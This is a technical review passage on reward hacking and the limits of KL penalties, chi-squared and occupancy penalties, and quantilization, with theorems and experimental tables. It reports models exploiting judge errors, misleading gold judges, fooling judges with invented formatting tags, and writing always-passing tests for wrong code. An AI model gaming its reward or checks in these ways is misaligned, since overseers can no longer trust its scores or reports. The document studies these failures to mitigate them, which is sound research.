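Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. With a budget of K nats, the gain in true value over the reference policy is at most

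σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from K applies even to a perfect judge, so ten nats of divergence can yield at most √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations of improvement. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the judge has no training data on any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M, so a tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

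To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each judge grew roughly as the square root of ln M, though ln M itself fitted the smallest judge about equally well. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had generated, and have not yet tested the law by training a policy.

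Their proof uses a judge whose scores are the best estimates the comparisons allow, and for such a judge the expected score of any policy equals its expected true value. Going past the limit is then harmless, because it adds divergence without raising or lowering true value. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured occur only when a judge's scores are wrong in a way that optimization can exploit.

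### Heavy tails and light tails

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can guarantee when they are more common. It models the judge score as the true value plus an error and examines the error's tail, meaning the chance that the error exceeds a large number x.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In symbols, for every t > 0,

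exp(t·x) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution without this property, such as a bell curve, is light-tailed. Power laws, in which the chance shrinks like 1/x³, for example, are heavy-tailed, and so are financial returns.

By Theorem 1, if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. The proof works by slightly raising the probability of plans that score above a very high threshold. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in one plan out of 100 raises the average score by about 15 and has a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million in one plan out of 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, but its divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

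With a light tail, making high scores rarer but more extreme doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. If the chance of a score above x is e^−x, then exceeding 1,000 once in 100 plans raises the average by about 10 and requires about 10 nats of divergence. Exceeding a million once in 100,000 plans gives about the same gain and requires about the same divergence. Theorem 2 proves that, in general, a limited divergence permits only a limited gain when the tail is light, and that this gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

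The solution formula also fails in the heavy-tailed case. The exponential weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite for every β. However strong the penalty, no policy has the best penalized score, because another always scores better.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A language model's next state is the text so far plus the new token, and the judge scores only the finished text. One can therefore raise the probability of whole texts according to their scores, then work out the token probabilities that produce this distribution. The resulting policy has a huge expected score and a tiny average divergence per token.

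If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, Theorem 2 implies that such a policy's true value can't be much above that of the reference policy, because its divergence is close to zero. Its enormous judge score is therefore nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" is too strong for this result, which is that optimization may achieve nothing, not that it must do damage. But Theorem 1 applies to losses too. If the harm done by plans is heavy-tailed, some policies very close to the base distribution are extremely harmful on average, and an optimizer would move toward them if the judge scored the harmful plans highly.

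These theorems prove that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about a common variant in which engineers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Their informal argument supposes that a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. When divergence is fixed and most of the score comes from extreme errors, the policy raises its score most by giving up quality to reach larger errors. They think true value would probably end up near that of the reference policy.

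### When the penalty is enough

Theorem 4 shows that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises expected true value without bound.

The weight exp((value + error)/β) equals exp(value/β) times exp(error/β), so when true value and error are independent, the policy selects for true value just as it would if the judge made no errors. Suppose both are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for true value and 4 for error. At a β of 0.5, the expected judge score rises by 10 points, of which 8 are error and 2 are true value, and the divergence is 10 nats. A perfect judge would have gained about 4.5 points at the same divergence, so the errors remove more than half of the possible improvement but never reverse it.

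Independence is a strong assumption because it requires a judge to make the same range of errors on excellent plans as on terrible ones, and Kwa and colleagues say that real judges seem to violate it. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only for plans of middling quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling plans with large errors, so selecting for them yields no improvement. The dependence is even stronger in the three-plan example, where only the worst plans are overrated.

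To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate unusually highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02.

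This is reassuring, but only about two older, fairly small models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain.

The gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Theorem 4 rules out if reward models have light tails and their errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, and that the features that make a text score too highly also tend to make it bad. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself account for the success of training on imperfect reward models.

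### Judges with a highest possible score

Scores from a judge that rates plans from 0 to 1 can't have a heavy tail, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within K nats of the base can raise such a judge's expected score by at most √(K/2). At 0.01 nats, the limit is about 0.07 points.

Limiting the judge score does not limit how bad a highly rated plan can be. In the three-plan example, all the judge scores lie between 0 and 1, yet expected true value still fell to −2.53. An upper limit prevents a score of a million, but when β is small, an error of half a point is enough to do harm.

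Limiting the scale can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks and earns a reward equal to its profit. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. A judge would create the same problem if it gave its lowest score both to a plan that wastes a year and to one that destroys a city.

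### Penalties with language-model judges

Recent experiments use judges much closer to the kind that would evaluate plans. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge design with gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its 0-to-9 ratings of answers, some by scoring immediately and others by reasoning first. They then trained three small chatbots against the Qwen3 judges.

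With judges that scored immediately, every chatbot ended up reward hacking, which means raising its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Most chatbots reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges led to a higher peak in the gold score and delayed its decline, but didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the setup that paired the largest of these judges with a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B. The chatbot showed similar reward hacking at all four penalty weights they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

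One reason, suggested by the solution formula, is that even the strongest penalty in the test was probably too weak to keep the chatbot near its starting point. The training algorithm rescales the scores of the answers to each prompt so that their standard deviation is 1. If one answer scores one standard deviation above another, a penalty weight of 0.1 then lets training multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. The rescaling also turns tiny differences into large ones when all the answers have nearly the same score. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it might also have prevented learning, as it did for the silent teacher in the previous section.

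Chatbots trained against the best of the judges that reasoned before scoring learned to mislead the gold judge as well. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the answers, after very high gold scores had made it appear that reasoning judges solved the problem. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the design assumes.

Ordinary validation would not have predicted these differences. On a fixed set of test answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first reached an agreement of 0.88 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect. Scoring guides written by the gold judge raised this to 0.90, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 0.89. Chatbots trained against the judge with scoring guides still hacked it, and their scores from the gold judge fell.

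### Where developers have dropped the penalty

Some developers now train without a KL penalty when a rule can check the answer, for example by comparing a math result with the known solution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo among those that have dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. The penalty slows training and limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Staying close to that point has less benefit when a rule compares answers, because the rule stays accurate however unusual the reasoning becomes.

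Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observe that optimization can continue much longer with checkable rewards than with reward models trained on preferences. When they trained for clinical counseling and creative writing with only a reward model, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

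Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations directly. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, using either a rule or a language-model judge to reward correct answers. The judge was also a small model and was given the right answer. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
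|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability when trained without a penalty and improved by 18 points when trained with one. These two results appear to come from single runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags.

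The penalty also helped with reward models trained on preferences. In a test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano rated a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers above reference answers 27.6% of the time when the model was trained with the penalty and 21.7% when it was trained without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52.8% with the penalty and 44.2% without it. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate, so early stopping alone didn't match the penalty here, contrary to what the 2022 experiments would suggest. They also tuned the penalty's strength for each model size, and the sensitivity to settings that Gao and colleagues warned about may explain the disagreement. Gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues' proposed alternative, did better than the penalty in all these tests.

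Why the penalty worked against this judge but failed against the one Liu and colleagues used is less clear. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of the training algorithm that doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation, so their penalty kept its strength when the answers had similar scores. The kind of mistake probably matters too. Strings of brackets and invented tags are very unlikely under the reference policy, so a judge has to overrate them by a large margin before training makes them common. A persuasive but bad plan in ordinary prose may be thousands of times more likely, so a much smaller error is enough to make it common.

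## Stronger penalties: chi-squared divergence and the states a plan reaches

A KL penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking can also stop useful learning. In coding tasks reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to write its own test function that always passes. Under one of the prompts, 49.8% of its answers combined such a test with a wrong solution. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this behavior, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 percentage points of its starting value.

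Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favors plans that are very rare under the reference policy. They also propose comparing the states the two policies reach, not only the actions they choose, so that a series of slightly unusual actions counts as a large departure if it leads to states the reference policy rarely reaches.

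### How chi-squared changes the best policy

Under a KL penalty, a plan's density ratio grows exponentially with its score. If the penalty is β times the chi-squared divergence instead, the best policy satisfies

p(x) / b(x) = 1 + ( s(x) − average score ) / 2β

where the average is taken over the base distribution. If this would make some ratios negative, those plans get probability zero and the ratios of the others still lie on a straight line.

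This makes rarity a much better protection. With a KL penalty, a plan that is 100,000 times rarer than another may need only about twice the score advantage to become common. With a chi-squared penalty, it needs roughly 100,000 times the advantage, which is impossible when the judge scores from 0 to 1. But excellent plans that are equally rare become just as hard to reach.

A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence, because KL never exceeds ln(1 + χ²). The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a policy puts 0.1% of its probability on a plan that the base distribution produces once in a billion samples. Its KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

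Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prefer chi-squared because it measures how far a judge's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The relation follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error under p ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · mean squared error under b )

The average error here is calculated without regard to sign. Similar reasoning shows that an optimizer can gain only a limited amount from heavy-tailed scores if their variance is finite. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization applies the penalty while training directly on recorded preferences. Their work is mainly theoretical, and Laidlaw and colleagues did more to test the idea.

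### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the judge score and true value have a positive correlation, r, under the reference policy. The judge may be arbitrarily wrong about plans that the reference policy never produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the judge score has a lower true value than the reference policy. A policy whose true value improves, but less than its score suggests, isn't hacking by this definition.

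Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the change in true value:

G_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ G_judge / σ_judge − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

G_true and G_judge are the optimized policy's increases over the reference policy in average true value and average judge score. The two σ's are the standard deviations of true value and judge score under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy.

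The proof also uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages and subtract r times true value from the judge score. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, so optimization can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further rise in the judge score must come from higher true value.

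In the three-plan example, r is about 0.11, σ_judge is 0.030 and σ_true is 0.109. The table compares two policies, one that draws at random from the top-scoring 1% of the base distribution and one that draws at random from the top-scoring 0.1%.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Gain in judge score | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.60 | 98 | 0.30 | at least 0.04 | 0.19 |
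| Top 0.1% | 4.74 | 180 | 0.32 | at least −2.79 | −0.78 |

KL divergence is almost the same for the useful policy and the harmful one, but chi-squared divergence nearly doubles. This is because type C plans make up 10% of the narrower draw and are 1,000 times as likely there as in the base distribution.

The theorem also suggests optimizing the judge score minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_judge · √(1 − r²). In the example, the best policy under this penalty chooses type B 98.4% of the time and type C 1.6%. Its true value is 0.62, a gain of 0.12, whereas the gain was below 0.001 under every KL penalty. The policy still boosts type C more than type B, but only by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 7 under the KL penalty with β = 0.1.

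The result depends on the weight λ. At 40% of the recommended λ, the policy is still slightly better than the reference policy, but at 10% its true value falls to −0.24. Raising λ 1% above the recommended value keeps the policy exactly at the reference policy, because G_judge / σ_judge can never exceed √χ², so any weight above σ_judge makes every departure a net loss.

### What the guarantee requires

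Choosing λ requires knowing r, but in the example the estimate of r from validation would usually be badly wrong. A sample of 1,000 plans most likely contains no type C plan, so r appears to be 1 and the formula gives no penalty. Without a penalty, the optimizer would choose type C every time.

Even with the right r, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every r between 0 and 1, in which some policy improves both judge score and true value but the lower limit never rises above zero. An optimizer that maximizes the limit then stays with the reference policy. They also construct cases, for every such r, in which maximizing the limit finds the best possible policy. Builders have no general way to know which case they are in. The result is close to the best achievable only if the reference policy was already close or the guaranteed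 gain is large enough to make up the difference.

A weaker correlation r reduces the gain the theorem can guarantee, even though the factor 1/r grows. At a chi-squared divergence of 98, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.55 standard deviations of true value when r is 0.11, and at most 6.2 when r is 0.9.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter limit. They considered every set of true values with the same average, standard deviation and correlation with the judge, and found the worst one for a given policy. Writing g for G_judge / σ_judge, their result is

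G_true / σ_true ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

In the three-plan example, this raises the guaranteed gain for the top 1% from 0.04 to 0.05. For the top 0.1% it gives −0.78, which matches the actual result. With only three types of plan, just two sets of true values fit the assumptions. In the original set, type C is worth −10, and in the other, type C is worth about 11.4 and type B only 0.44. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether the rare plans are very bad or very good. The top 1% gains 0.19 under the original values and 0.05 under the alternative, so 0.05 is the largest gain that can be guaranteed.

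### From actions to the states they lead to

For a policy that acts repeatedly, the theorem uses the occupancy measure in place of a distribution over plans. The occupancy of a state s and action a is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P( state s and action a at step t )

where the sum runs over all steps t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to one. A policy's true value is the average true reward over its occupancy measure, so the theorem and its proof carry over unchanged.

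Limits on actions alone give no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-squared and a family of related divergences, however steeply the penalty grows. Their counterexample includes a good state with an exit to a bad state. The judge scores the bad state higher, and the agent can't leave it. If the reference policy takes the exit once in 100 steps and the optimized policy takes it twice, the KL divergence at each step in the good state is only about 0.004 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states still falls from a half to a third. If both exit rates are ten times lower and the discount factor is 0.999, the divergence per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the good state's share falls by the same amount.

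The proof covers penalties on the average divergence per step. A limit on the total divergence over a whole course of action, like the budgets Cohen and colleagues recommended, avoids this counterexample because the total can't be smaller than the divergence between the occupancy measures. But the total grows even when an agent takes an unusual route to an ordinary state, so the limit can block a larger number of harmless changes.

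Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities, because nobody has a formula for how often a policy will bring a patient's glucose to a given level. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. A perfectly trained discriminator's output equals the logarithm of the density ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

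1. Run both policies and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
3. Subtract (λ / √χ²) · ratio from the judge's score at each step, using the discriminator's estimates.
4. Update the policy on the adjusted scores.

Exponentiating the discriminator's output can produce very large numbers, so training crashed without a cap on the penalty at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues also discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². This stabilizes training but weakens the response to very rare events. If a policy does something unprecedented 0.1% of the time, the trimming removes all of it from the χ² estimate, leaving only the capped penalty on those steps.

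### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulators from the first section and in three other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the policy chooses the level of lockdown, and the judge score leaves out political costs. In a chatbot setting, a 70-million-parameter judge scores a 1.4-billion-parameter model during training, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the true value. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, which earns a high judge score.

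The table gives the median true value over five training runs, at whichever penalty weight worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy columns compare states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
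| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulators, policies trained with penalties on actions barely improved on the reference policy or did slightly worse. In the glucose simulator, occupancy penalties closed most of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on true value. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone and closed only about a fifth of the corresponding gap. In the gridworld, the chi-squared policy beat the one trained on true value, so the true-value column isn't a strict upper limit.

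The chatbot comparison isolates the change from KL to chi-squared. The two penalties' best medians are close, but chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of the nine weights tested, while KL beat it at only two. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the chatbots' answers with the reference policy's. At the best weights, the chi-squared chatbots won 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run. The KL chatbots ranged from 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

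These results somewhat overstate how well every method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by looking at true value. Builders normally can't do that, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out. Training also doesn't follow the theory exactly. In the glucose simulator, a chi-squared occupancy penalty with λ equal to σ_judge should have left the policy at the reference, but the median result was −113, far below the reference policy's −72.6. Errors in training or in the discriminator presumably caused the difference.

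Liu, Sun and Zheng found one such error in the original algorithm, where the discriminator got so few updates that policies still visited states and actions the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. Their bound on its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound can take 16 times as much data. They then trained policies against their worst-case limit in the same five settings. This improved worst-case results, and true value stayed competitive.

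### When no weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) test the penalty more critically in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They took three policies for each of four gridworlds: a cautious reference policy trained where no hack was available, a policy that hacks, and one trained on the true reward. They asked whether any weight λ would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest penalized score.

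If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the good one, λ has to satisfy

(S_hack − S_good) / (D_hack − D_good) < λ < (S_good − S_ref) / D_good

where S is a policy's judge score and D is its occupancy divergence from the reference. Below this range the hack wins, and above it the reference policy does. The range can be empty when the best policy behaves very differently from the reference, or when the hack scores very highly.

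Often, no penalty weight worked. In a world with rocks and diamonds, none worked in any of ten training runs, with either KL or the square root of chi-squared as the penalty. In the tomato world, some weight worked in at most three of the ten runs, depending on the divergence and on how random the policies were. Results were better in a world with an occasionally absent supervisor, where some weight worked in four to ten runs.

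The reference policies were very different, which may explain why the tomato result seems to conflict with the success of Laidlaw and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so a nearly ideal policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy that had never been exposed to the full environment. Their test is also demanding, because a penalty passes only if the best policy wins outright. A penalty that fails might still select some other policy that improves on the reference.

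### Single replies and long-running agents

For a chatbot that answers once, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent, because the policy controls only the answer (the action) and not the prompt (the state). Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences also agree when each token counts as an action, provided the token divergences are added up, because only one sequence of tokens can lead to a given partial text.

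An agent that uses tools can reach the same situation in many ways, and chance affects where it ends up. The two kinds of penalty can then differ, but only if the state describes the world. If the state is the agent's complete transcript, each state again has only one possible history, so the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out of the density ratio and the ratio depends only on what the agent wrote. To detect unfamiliar consequences, engineers would have to compare things like account balances, changed files or patients' glucose levels.

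The closest existing method for language-model agents, from *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), puts a KL limit on occupancy, but its states are transcripts. It gives the agent's early actions more weight than its later ones. Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested it on 7-billion-parameter models in simulated shopping, science and household tasks. Compared with ordinary preference training, it raised Llama 2's average shopping score from 0.641 to 0.666 but lowered its score on familiar household tasks from 0.474 to 0.433. The experiments measured task success, not resistance to reward hacking.

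Penalties on tokens are also weak when a few words decide the outcome. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Changing the whole chain of reasoning would incur a penalty at many tokens, so the model can earn the reward with a smaller penalty by changing only the short final answer. The same problem could arise with an agent, whose decisive command may be just as short.

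Chi-squared divergence is also hard to use on the exact wording of long outputs. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that during training on long reasoning tasks, each token's density ratio stayed fairly steady, while the ratio for the whole preceding text drifted further from one. The paper compares the model with the slightly older version that generated its training samples, not with a fixed reference policy, but the arithmetic is the same. In its simplified model, if the log of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence after 1,000 tokens is 5 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. A strict chi-squared limit on wording would therefore rule out many harmless rewrites.

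Cai and colleagues avoid the explosion by using the geometric mean of the token ratios. This made training more stable and improved results in math and coding, but limiting this mean wouldn't limit the total departure. If every token is 1.01 times more likely than before, the mean stays at 1.01 however long the text is.

Language-model agents readily hack rewards in the kind of world where occupancy penalties worked best. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the tomato gridworld and eight others to text. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. Training smaller models on the visible reward in several of these worlds widened the gap between visible and hidden reward. Finer credit for individual actions, prompts to explore and a bonus for varied behavior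 didn't fix it. No one seems to have tested an occupancy penalty on such agents with a discriminator that takes the grid, instead of the transcript, as input.

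## Sampling from the best fraction: quantilization and best-of-N

Under a penalty, a large enough false score can still make a rare plan common. In a 2016 workshop paper, AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits this effect however high the score. A quantilizer ranks the plans in the base distribution by judge score and draws one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. For example, it draws from the top 1% when q is 0.01. Setting q to 1 reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, the quantilizer approaches always picking the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution can produce.

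*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer based on human behavior as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. In one example, a system that has to cure cancer finds that cancer rates fall when another terminal illness becomes more common. People rarely propose spreading another illness to reduce cancer, so even if the judge scores that plan highly, it makes up only a small share of the plans the quantilizer might draw.

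### Why no plan becomes more than 1/q times likelier

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the plans by judge score, highest first.
2. Go down the list until the plans' combined base probability reaches q.
3. Draw one of these plans, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The plans in the top fraction have a combined probability of q, so dividing each one's base probability by q makes the total equal one:

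p(x) = b(x) / q for plans in the top fraction, and 0 for plans below it

A plan that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is less than b(x)/q. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q.

This also limits expected harm. Let h(x) be the harm that plan x does, which is zero or more. Then

expected harm under the quantilizer = Σ p(x) · h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(x) · h(x)

If plans from the base distribution do $1 of harm on average, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 does at most $100 of harm on average. This limit holds even if the builders don't know which plans are harmful or why.

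A quantilizer has the highest expected judge score of any policy that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, no matter which plans are harmful. All the harm could come from a single plan, so a policy that meets this limit can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under this cap by giving the best-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next-best plan, and so on until no probability is left.

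The cap implies a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q) and a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/q − 1. For a q of 0.01, these limits are 4.6 nats and 99. Limiting either divergence doesn't imply the same cap, because both are averages, and a policy can make a very rare plan thousands of times more likely without raising them much.

### The three plans again

The table applies the procedure to the example with ordinary plans (A), excellent plans (B) and plans that mislead the judge (C).

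| q | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected judge score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 0.9899 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.28 |

The harm bound matches these results exactly because type C always lands in the top fraction. The judge overrates type C by 11 points, which averages 0.0011 points per plan under the base distribution. If we count this overrating as the harm, true value is at least the judge score minus 0.0011/q. At a q of 0.01, this lower bound is 0.802 − 0.11, or about 0.69.

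The best q is about 0.01, and below about 0.0036 the quantilizer does worse than the base distribution. With the best q, it does better than any chi-squared penalty because it raises the probabilities of types B and C by the same factor. A chi-squared penalty reaches at most 0.62 in this example.

The size of a false score makes no difference once a plan is in the top fraction. Under a KL penalty, doubling type C's score could make the policy choose it almost every time. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 uses only the order of the scores, so it draws type C 1% of the time whether its score is 1, 2 or a million. But it draws type C just as often if the score is 0.81, so a small error that lifts a plan over the cutoff has the same effect as a huge one. The expected true value also still depends on the size of the real harm, and would be about −9.2 if type C were worth −1,000.

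### When hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

The bound above requires an average of the harm alone, but builders may only be able to measure an average in which hidden benefits cancel some of the hidden harm. For this case, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true value as the judge score plus an unmodelled part, and assumes that this part averages at least −k under the base distribution. The best available guarantee then depends on how large or small the unmodelled part can be for a single plan.

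| Unmodelled value of any plan | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | its expected judge score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Maximizer or base distribution | the larger of (highest score − c) and (average score − k) |
| No limit | Base distribution | average score − k |

If c is zero in the first row, meaning the judge never underrates a plan, the result is Taylor's bound. Otherwise, the last term grows quickly. In the three-plan example with q = 0.01, allowing for an underrating of 0.01 lowers the guarantee from 0.69 to −0.30. Underrating each of the 99% of plans below the cutoff by 0.01 could hide an average overrating of about 1.1 points in the top 1%.

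In the second row, a plan below the cutoff might have an enormous hidden benefit, which would keep the average acceptable even if every plan above the cutoff lost c. The quantilizer would then lose as much as the maximizer, and from a lower starting score. If hidden harm and hidden benefit are both unlimited, any departure from the base distribution could do harm, because the plans it makes more likely could be the harmful ones and the plans it makes less likely could be the beneficial ones.

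Carey's theorem requires a limit on how much the judge can underrate a plan. A rare plan can be terrible, as long as the average stays acceptable. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote the opposite, that the guarantee needs a limit on how much the score can exceed a plan's actual value.

This problem may be common. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Many human decisions may be like this if their distant effects are large. Their average value would then look harmless only because large benefits and large harms cancel out.

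### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where each agent's score was a poor measure of the real aim. Human players supplied the base distribution. Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the human attempts, with q between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Game | Score given to the agent | Real aim | Human attempts | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
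|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at a q of 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball between bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

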